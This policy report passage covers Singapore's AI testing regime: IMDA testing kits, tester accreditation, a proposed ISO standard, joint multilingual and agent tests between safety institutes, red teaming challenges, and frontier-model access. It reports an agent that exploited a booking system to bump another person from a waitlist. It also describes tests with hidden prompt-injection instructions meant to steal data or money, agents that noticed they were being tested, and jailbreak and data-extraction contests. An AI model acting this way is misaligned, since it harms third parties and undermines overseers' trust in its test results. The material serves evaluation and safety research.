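The kit advises companies to test the finished product first and then its parts, as SoftServe did at the hospital. It also goes further than AI Verify on pass marks. IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all products but tells companies to set their own before testing, so that they cannot change it after seeing the scores. For known prompts that seek illegal content or involve high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, it recommends allowing no failures. In other cases, a company might compare its product with a human doing the same job or with the previous version.

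IMDA gives the example of Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, which agencies can change. The kit is voluntary, and companies can lower a pass mark after the test if they can justify it. A company that follows the advice will at least have a record of what it originally considered safe.

AI agents need a different kind of test because they take actions as well as answer questions. IMDA released a separate kit for them on 14 October 2026, after consulting Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the logs of the agent's actions, then keep monitoring and retesting.

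The logs matter because an agent can do what its user asked in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only for a booking might have counted this as a success. Under the new toolkit, a tester would also check which tools the agent used, what information it opened, and whether it stayed within its permissions.

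### Accrediting the testers

Few companies that want an outside tester can judge whether a testing firm is good. Some participants in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme for this reason. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* quotes one of them, Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro. The organisers had already listed possible accreditation and future standards among the pilot's aims.

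Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. On 14 October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each firm or its wider network had tested products in the pilot.

The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, awards the accreditation. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, its assessors check whether a firm can carry out the tests it sells, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and require a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers specific skills, so a firm accredited to test for one kind of risk may not be accredited for another.

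The AI Verify Foundation warns buyers that a testing firm's accreditation does not guarantee that the products it tests are safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to a product.

The AI Verify Foundation is separate from SAC, the national body whose accreditations other countries recognise, so the foundation's list gives a hospital in Germany or Japan no formal reason to accept a report from one of the five firms. People abroad may still trust the list if the firms do good work.

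Singapore's accreditation scheme for AI testers also competes with one from CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST has opened accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI. Singapore's scheme covers a wider range of risks, but CREST does not belong to any one government.

### Who pays the tester

In the sandbox, the company that owns the product chooses its tester after commercial discussions and may pay it. External assurance usually works this way, and Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) describes it as the work of professionals under contract. The obvious objection is that a tester who wants the next contract has a reason to choose easy tests and play down failures.

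The strength of that reason depends on who will read the report. Engineers who want to find faults before a launch gain nothing from a lenient tester, and the sandbox's confidentiality suits them. But if the company plans to show the report to a buyer or a regulator, a lenient tester becomes more valuable to it than a strict one. The foundation promotes accreditation partly as a way for companies to win the confidence of others, so the conflict of interest will matter more if the programme succeeds.

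Accreditation should keep out firms that lack the skill to find faults, and a firm that has to renew every year risks losing its accreditation. At a foundation event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence". But the criteria the foundation published before the launch did not include independence from clients. Chee lists competence, track record, delivery capability and financial sustainability. A firm could meet all four and still be lenient with a client. If reports stay confidential, as results do in the sandbox, the foundation may never learn of it.

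Established accreditation schemes make impartiality a separate requirement. In Britain, for example, UKAS uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard with rules on conflicts of interest, to assess bodies that certify AI management systems. The organisations being certified pay these bodies, so the rules reduce conflicts of interest but do not remove them.

The foundation also has ties to the firms it accredits. It offers to introduce them to customers, and Resaro is a premier member. There is no public sign that membership helped Resaro, which already had a track record from the pilot. Even so, an accreditor that promotes the firms it assesses will find it awkward to withdraw a firm's accreditation. The foundation could reduce both problems by requiring firms to disclose their ties to clients and by having a second firm repeat a sample of each tester's work.

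### The proposed ISO standard

Participants in the pilot also wanted different testers to reach the same result when they examine the same system. To address this, Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an ISO standard on testing generative AI systems that take text as input and produce text as output. It covers benchmarking, red teaming, how to interpret results and which documents testers should keep.

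Officials presented the proposal on 20 April 2026, when the ISO and IEC committee on AI opened a week-long meeting in Singapore. According to Indiplomacy (2026), more than 250 experts attended from over 35 countries, including the United States and China. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from Germany's standards body, DIN, dates the project's start to 12 September 2025, seven months before the meeting. Singapore therefore took its ideas to ISO a year before the foundation accredited its first tester.

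According to ISO, the project is an approved work item and a working group has prepared a draft. The result will be a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing and which ranks below a full international standard. National members still have to approve the text. Singapore proposed the project and can argue for its own methods, but a joint working group is now responsible for the draft, and experts from other countries in that group can rewrite it.

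The proposal draws on Singapore's experience and on others' work. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which contains the proposal's text, names Moonshot and Inspect, a British tool, as examples of open-source testing software. The proposal also builds on a separate ISO project on red teaming, registered in April 2025. Singapore contributes by combining these methods for one common type of product.

The standard will not set numerical requirements, such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes sense, because a hospital needs far more evidence than a shop does. But one tester could then use 50 prompts and another 5,000, reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and both comply. If the final text requires testers to report how many prompts they used and how they chose them, a buyer could at least see why the results differ and which deserves more trust.

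The scope also excludes attacks that corrupt a model's training data, systems that work with images or sound, and much of what an agent does when it uses tools and changes records. IMDA's October kit already addresses those agent actions. In *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026), Ng warned that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace". Singapore can revise its own kits within months, but it needs other countries' agreement to change an ISO text.

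## Joint tests between governments and access to frontier models

Different testers can get different results from the same AI system, which is the problem behind the proposed ISO standard. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has worked on this problem with other governments since 2024. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. In joint exercises, they run the same tests on the same models and investigate why results differ. These exercises have given Singapore a large role in how governments test AI across languages, but there is no public evidence that they have given it early access to a frontier model.

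### The network and its tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the small states considered here, only Singapore has its own seat. Denmark, Sweden and Finland take part through the EU, while Switzerland, Israel and Norway are outside the network.

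In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's work changed less than its name, because its tests had been about methods from the start.

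| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Size | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen, in one of three benchmarks | Three public benchmarks | Software compared answers with a key |
| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Ten | 699 prompts in the full set, over 6,000 new translations | One language model, then people |
| Agents, July 2025: fraud and data leakage | Two unnamed models | Nine | 156 tasks per language | Two language models, and people |
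| Agents, July 2025: cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Mostly automated |
| Singapore and South Korea, January 2026 | Three unnamed models | Not compared | 11 scenarios, 660 runs | One language model; people checked 10% |
| Singapore and South Korea, June 2026 | Three unnamed models | Not compared | 12 scenarios, 720 runs | One language model, with a qualitative review |

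### Three institutes, one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used well-known benchmarks, including a set of school mathematics problems, because they wanted to compare the testers more than to learn about the model.

All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore scored it at 89.9% on the mathematics, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs and found that their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much the model could write before being cut off. A model cut off before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was right. With these faults fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the International Network of AI Safety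 Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

Scores on a reading test also differed, though no team had made a mistake. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions to the model and got a score of 82.7, while Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the other two are closer to what a casual user would get. A government that uses another institute's score needs to know which of these it reflects.

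The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Singapore led this work in the next exercise.

### Ten languages and a lenient grader

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual test, which the network first reported in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and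 Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

Singapore ran the prompts through its Moonshot toolkit. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people fluent in the language then reviewed the same answers. Where the two judgments differed, the human one counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 14 percentage points.

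The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between automated grader and people |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

For Japanese, this disagreement is larger than the gap between languages that the test was meant to measure. If every error ran in the same direction, an automated score of 80% could correspond to a human score of about 61%. Many of the errors, though not all, did run in one direction. Typically the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named man. The model advised consulting a professional but also explained what the test would need. The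 grader marked this acceptable, but the human reviewer did not.

Translation caused other problems. Canada's reviewers, who handled Cantonese, found that one prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement concerned the works of T.S. Eliot, which have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models did not refuse outright, which would be impolite, so a grader cannot rely on finding a flat "no". Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

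The results are limited because they come from a single run per language and most languages had few reviewers. Vij and colleagues also do not reveal which of the two models got which score, so a Malaysian company choosing between them would learn that the choice matters but not which model did better.

In a separate strand, Britain tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity, using over 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the teams saved time by agreeing on their prompting methods in advance, which they had not done for the pilot.

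*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Singapore ran the models, built the tools and led the analysis, while Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the section on them. The study found no record that Kenya had direct access to the models. Both could be downloaded, so Kenya did not need the developers to grant it access, but running models of that size takes computing power and engineers. Kenya had a larger role in the next exercise, writing ten fraud tasks and the accompanying tools.

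### Agents that use tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in Singapore's strand. Some were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

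The stronger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the weaker one passed 23%. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused an innocent request or could not work its tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

Because the pass rate mixed safety with competence, it could also make agents look safer than they were. Hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that the agents were simply worse at following Farsi instructions, including malicious ones. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

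Two language models graded the agents this time, and their verdicts differed from those of human graders far more often than the earlier grader's had. One differed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were over whether the task was malicious. Both models, for example, classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. In other cases, an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders usually failed it, but the models sometimes passed it.

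The graders were generally more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Testers therefore cannot correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score, and someone has to check a sample in each language.

A few agents also noticed that they were in a test. Reviewers counted at least seven such cases in English. One agent created a false identity as asked, but advised people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, partly to keep agents from noticing that they are being tested.

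The cybersecurity strand had faults of its own. Its tasks came from public collections of hacking puzzles, and one required the agent to open a file but gave its name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py. This mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Problems with the test environment turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Better agents might have worked around them, but the scores probably understate what these two could do. This kind of error is a particular concern for an institute testing whether a model is dangerous, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

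### The same office, built twice

In 2026 Singapore and South Korea went further and ran their own joint test. They wrote realistic office tasks in which nobody attacks the agent, and each institute built its own version of the office, with working email, calendars and databases. In one task, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a reminder, meant only for the assistant's own side, to consider suing that company.

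The institutes graded whether the agent did the job separately from whether it protected the data. This separation is useful because an agent that fails at a task may have no chance to leak anything, for example if it cannot send an email. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in Korea's version of the first-round test, the weakest agent met only 7% of the requirements for doing the job but 60% of those for safety. The safety score is almost meaningless because 82% of the safety checks never came into play.

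*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure in the second round. In Singapore's runs of a task about a late laptop delivery, two of the three agents did everything the customer service job required but mishandled the data in every run.

The most useful finding for other testers is how much the two institutes' results differed, even though they used the same models, tasks and grader. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's version of the office, but in 21 of 60 in Korea's. If the two versions were equally hard, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The institutes also found different agents best at completing the tasks.

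The institutes' safety results were closer in June than in January. In the January round, the share of runs in which an agent handled the data perfectly differed between the institutes by 12 to 22 percentage points. In June the difference was never more than 8. The institutes had refined their tests after the first round, but the models and some of the tasks had also changed, so better methods may not explain all of the improvement.

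### What became shared practice

Each exercise changed how the institutes ran the next. After the pilot, they began agreeing on settings in advance. After the multilingual test, they added a second automated grader and kept the graders' verdicts out of the reviewers' main worksheet so that reviewers would not simply copy them. By 2026, Singapore and South Korea were replacing broad questions with narrow factual ones. Their grader now checked whether an email contained a password, for example, rather than "sensitive information". People who checked a sample in January still disagreed with the grader on 18% of safety verdicts, compared with 6% or 7% of verdicts on whether the agent had completed its task.

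The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises testers to compare automated scores with human judgement on a representative sample, which is also the main lesson of the exercises that Singapore led. The guide refers readers to IMDA's Starter Kit and lists Moonshot and Britain's Inspect as sources of ready-made benchmarks.

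Still, the guide builds mostly on an American document, NIST's draft on automated benchmarks. CAISI, the American institute, says the consensus reached in San Diego reflects many of its own efforts. The guide also leaves out red teaming, most questions about agents, and how to interpret results. Singapore has done much of its work on red teaming and agents. For the Seoul meeting, its institute wrote the network's companion paper on testing whole systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the focus of the next guidance. Singapore's experience with agents may therefore influence the next guide more than it did this one.

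### The regional red teaming challenge

Singapore has also invited people from across Asia to red team AI systems in their own languages. The first AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, in late 2024, drew over 350 participants from nine countries, most of them online. They tried to get four models to produce harmful stereotypes: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a model built in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages. Before the event, participants from each country named the three kinds of bias that most concerned people there, so the organisers did not have to rely on a list of biases drawn up abroad.

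The attacks by invited experts produced over 1,000 successful prompts, according to IMDA (2025). Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that nearly 70% of the biased answers were in regional languages and that 86.1% took only one prompt. The second figure may partly reflect the scoring, because the organisers gave points for succeeding with as few prompts as possible. The first depends on how many attempts people made in each language. Without that number, it doesn't show that the models were more biased in Thai or Malay than in English.

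The second challenge, in January 2026, brought together over 80 people from 14 Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a shift from testing models for bias to testing finished applications for data leaks. The challenge was a capture-the-flag contest, in which players win by extracting hidden information. This makes scoring much easier, because a player either has the secret or doesn't, whereas people can disagree about whether a remark is a stereotype. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in local Southeast Asian languages, even though their developers had trained them for those languages.

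This agrees with the jailbreaking results in the multilingual test, but not with the privacy results, where models did worse in English. In the multilingual test, the models had to respond well to a single question about private information, while in the challenge a person kept attacking the application until an attempt succeeded.

### Three kinds of access

The named models in the network's tests (Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma) were all free to download, so the institutes didn't need permission to test them. The leading American developers don't release their best models this way. A government that wants to test those models can have three kinds of access.

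Testers with public access use the model as any customer would, through an app or a programming interface. They can test how well it handles different languages, how politely it responds and much of its resistance to attack, but only after its release. Testers with access before release can report a fault while the developer still has time to fix it or delay the launch. Testers with access to the model's internals can study the calculations behind an answer or retrain the model to bring out abilities that don't normally appear. Access to internals matters most if the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

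Singapore signed agreements with two American companies in 2026, and Norway signed one with Britain.

| Agreement | What the parties agreed | Access before release | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Microsoft, 12 June | To develop tests together, including across languages, and explore ways to access frontier models | No public commitment | No public commitment |
| Singapore and Anthropic, 14 October | To hold technical exchanges on evaluating Anthropic's models | Anthropic says Singapore gets no priority | No public commitment |
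| Britain and Norway, 12 November | To share testing practice and knowledge of advanced AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Microsoft agreement came two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected firms. IMDA called this one way of ensuring security and argued that earlier access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences. Microsoft is an odd partner for this purpose because it is not among the leading developers. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports IMDA's point that Microsoft has its own models and sells access to those of OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud, but that is public access rather than early access. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with the British and American institutes.

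Anthropic signed its agreement with Singapore's digital ministry on the day it opened an office in the city. That day, Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models and that any organisation can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) also notes that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is one of Anthropic's main backers and led a $30 billion investment round in February. The Singaporean state now has a financial interest in a company whose models its own institute evaluates. Nothing suggests that this has affected any test, but the institute would do well to explain publicly how it keeps its evaluations separate from that interest.

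Norway's agreement is with the British government and involves no developer. The two governments intend to share good practice between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, and to exchange knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway could still gain a good deal, since it would need years to build up Britain's experience alone. How much it gains will depend on what Britain is allowed to share, and the ministers did not say whether this includes the results of confidential tests.

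### Washington's control over access

American developers can also keep their promises only as far as the US government allows. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the day Singapore signed with Microsoft, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, called the result a licensing system in practice.

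The withdrawal lasted 19 days, long enough to ruin a test under way. It showed that testers can lose access even to publicly available models. Using Microsoft's cloud would not avoid this problem, because Microsoft is also an American company. A government that can make a company withdraw a released model could presumably also stop it from showing an unreleased one to testers in Singapore.

Other governments cannot easily plan for this. In early November, the administration was still withholding information about how the framework operates, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is therefore no public rule on whether an institute in Singapore or Oslo may see a model during the 30 days, afterwards, or only when customers do. Membership of the network does not provide access, because members share methods but not models.

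### What developers need from small states

On one view, small states test what developers choose to show them. Singapore's ministers come close to saying this. In October, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon to ask for openness and early warning of incidents. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

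The opposing view is that developers also depend on such states. A company in California may have few staff who can tell whether a Telugu answer is harmful or merely garbled, and the joint tests showed that it cannot leave this judgement to an automated grader. There are signs of demand for this help. Microsoft's agreement covers testing across languages, and the American company Scale AI has agreed to develop benchmarks with IMDA, starting with Singapore law. Anthropic has commercial reasons to want its models to work well in Singapore, where Claude use is nearly six times what the population size would predict.

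But developers can meet much of this need without giving anything up. They can hire Telugu speakers or read the published reports. Small states also don't need special access for most of the work they do best, since a tester can try Malay prompts on a chatbot the day it is released. They would need it to test for dangerous capabilities before launch, but Singapore's advantages are less obvious there. No developer has publicly said that it changed a model because of the joint tests or the red teaming challenge.

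A model's safeguards may stop it from helping with a biological weapon in English but fail in another language, which the person asking need not speak because translation software is free. A weakness in Malay or Kiswahili is therefore also a danger in London and New York. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, addresses this concern for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It cites Singapore's first red teaming challenge as evidence of culture-specific blind spots. The danger from such gaps is Singapore's best argument for early access to models, because attackers can look for the same gaps once a model is public.

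## Singapore's hedging between the United States and China

The US government can cut Singapore's testers off from American models and controls exports of the chips that run them. Singapore still tries to stay useful to China. It hosts Huawei and Alibaba as well as Google and Amazon, invites Chinese scientists to its safety conferences, and holds official talks on technology with both governments. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) argues that states in this position can gain influence from the rivalry, partly because nobody fully understands how AI systems work.

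### Tran's case for the state in the middle

A large model's calculations involve billions of numbers, and someone who can read all of them may still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Tran cites image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the background. Software that claims to explain a model's answers only partly solves this problem. Two explanation methods can give contradictory reasons for the same answer, and SHAP, which AI Verify uses, shows which inputs are associated with a prediction but not what caused it. Companies and governments also withhold information to protect trade secrets and national security.

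People who cannot check an AI model's reasoning have to rely on tests, audits, certificates and disclosure rules. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approved drugs without knowing exactly how they worked, relying on clinical trials, phased approvals and monitoring after sale. This reliance shifts authority from the engineers who built a system to the institutions that certify and audit it. The United States and China also cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so a technically able third state, which Tran calls a "technological swing state", could certify, translate and mediate.

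Tran describes three strategies and illustrates each with one country. South Korea practises delay and hedging, which here means putting off commitments that would be hard to reverse. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea won temporary waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust.

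Singapore practises selective alignment, cooperating with each power on particular tasks without joining either camp. India practises normative intermediation, changing how other countries describe the problem. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

Tran allows that a state may use several strategies at once, and Singapore uses all three. It has delayed its answer to an invitation to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China proposed. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) told parliament in September that it would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China. Singapore's Cyber Dialogue with the United States and Digital Policy Dialogue with China, both mentioned in the same reply, are an example of selective alignment.

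Singapore also tries to change what the debate is about. In a 2026 speech at a forum on ties with China, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that countries need not regulate AI in the same way, but should agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards apply and how to report incidents, "so that competition does not become recklessness" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

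### Three premises and Singapore's record

Tran's first premise, that opacity gives authority to testers, holds only when the developer doesn't fully understand its own model. A company may not know how its model behaves in Telugu, for example, so it can learn from an outside test. But a developer that keeps its model secret decides who may test it and for how long. This secrecy weakens Singapore, which still has no priority access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Tran treats both kinds of opacity as a resource for the state in the middle.

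The second premise is that others will rely on the intermediary's certificates. Tran writes that Singapore's certifications and audit rules gain authority across Southeast Asia because so much of the region's data and cloud traffic runs through the city. The record supports the weaker claim that ASEAN governments borrowed the structure of Singapore's advice. Neither AI Verify nor Singapore's list of accredited AI testers has formal standing abroad, and storing data in Singapore doesn't oblige a foreign company to use either.

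Tran also argues that Singapore can change partners easily. South Korea has expensive factories tied into supply chains, whereas Singapore's strengths are in data governance, cybersecurity and standards, which it can use with many partners. However, assets that are easy to move are often easy for others to replace. South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips, so alienating it would seriously harm the United States, whereas the United States could do without a Singaporean questionnaire. An American chip-export rule of early 2025, since rescinded, gave South Korea trusted-partner status, known as Tier 1, and with it some protection from the controls.

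Tran counts Singapore's data centres among its sources of power, but advanced AI needs chips that Singapore can obtain only on terms set by the United States.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best claim to be a broker rests on a meeting of scientists it hosted in 2025. In February of that year, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. According to Euronews (2025), Singapore's government chose not to wait for the next summit, a year away in India, and held its own conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. The resulting text, the Singapore Consensus, was published on 8 May.

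According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight drafted the document before the meeting. Two members, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, were from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The committee drew on Bengio's report and on existing research plans from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NIST and others. All participants then commented on the draft in several rounds, in writing and in person, and only the points on which they broadly agreed stayed in the final text.

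The Consensus sorts research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, more repeatable measurements, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to that specification, and check that it complies.
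- **Control** covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when they misbehave.

The American participants included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. The list of contributors includes nobody from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry. Everyone took part as an individual, so participants could endorse a research priority without committing their employers to it.

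### Why testing was easier to agree on than limits

Song and colleagues base their appeal on "areas of mutual interest", research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. They compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but exchange safety information. A company that invents a better way to detect dangerous capabilities loses little by sharing it, and an accident at one company can harm the rest.

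A limit on development, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in training, would hold back whoever had planned to exceed it and might keep the country that is behind from catching up. Each side would also want proof that the other was complying. A testing method requires no such proof, because a Chinese laboratory can benefit from it whether or not an American one uses it.

Researchers can also agree to study a question when they disagree about the answer. Song and colleagues call for work on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which developers must act. People who want very strict thresholds and people who want loose ones can both support that work. Song and colleagues left policy research out of the text.

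Celine Yang argues in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that technical safety is hard to separate from politics, because culture and politics shape what people mean by "safety" and "risk". China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values". A tester applying those rules could fail a chatbot for an answer about Chinese politics that an American tester would pass. Her argument applies much less to biological weapons or systems that escape human control, since neither the American nor the Chinese government wants these outcomes. Singapore is likely to find more agreement on these dangers than on what a chatbot may say.

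### The second exchange

Singapore held the exchange again in May 2026. A new edition of the text, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, followed that summer, with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | More than 100 people, 11 countries | More than 100 contributors, 13 countries |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
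| American developers listed | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese technology companies listed | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| US federal agencies listed | None | None |

The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change. In 2025 the Chinese participants were mainly academics and researchers at publicly backed institutes, who can study safety but don't decide what Alibaba or ByteDance releases. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also contributed in 2026. Five of the 14 members of the new steering committee came from Chinese organisations. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

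Societal resilience, the new research area, means preparing society for failures that developers do not prevent, for example by repairing software flaws faster and screening commercial DNA orders. In 2025 it was a subsection of control. The contributors gave it more weight because misuse was growing and because models that anyone can download, which developers cannot recall once people have copied them, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

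The companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including least privilege (an agent receives only the permissions its task requires) and interruptibility (people can stop it). For each principle, the report describes the rules or guidance in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, then the methods companies use. This is the same kind of work as Singapore's crosswalks, and it extends to Chinese rules as well as Western ones.

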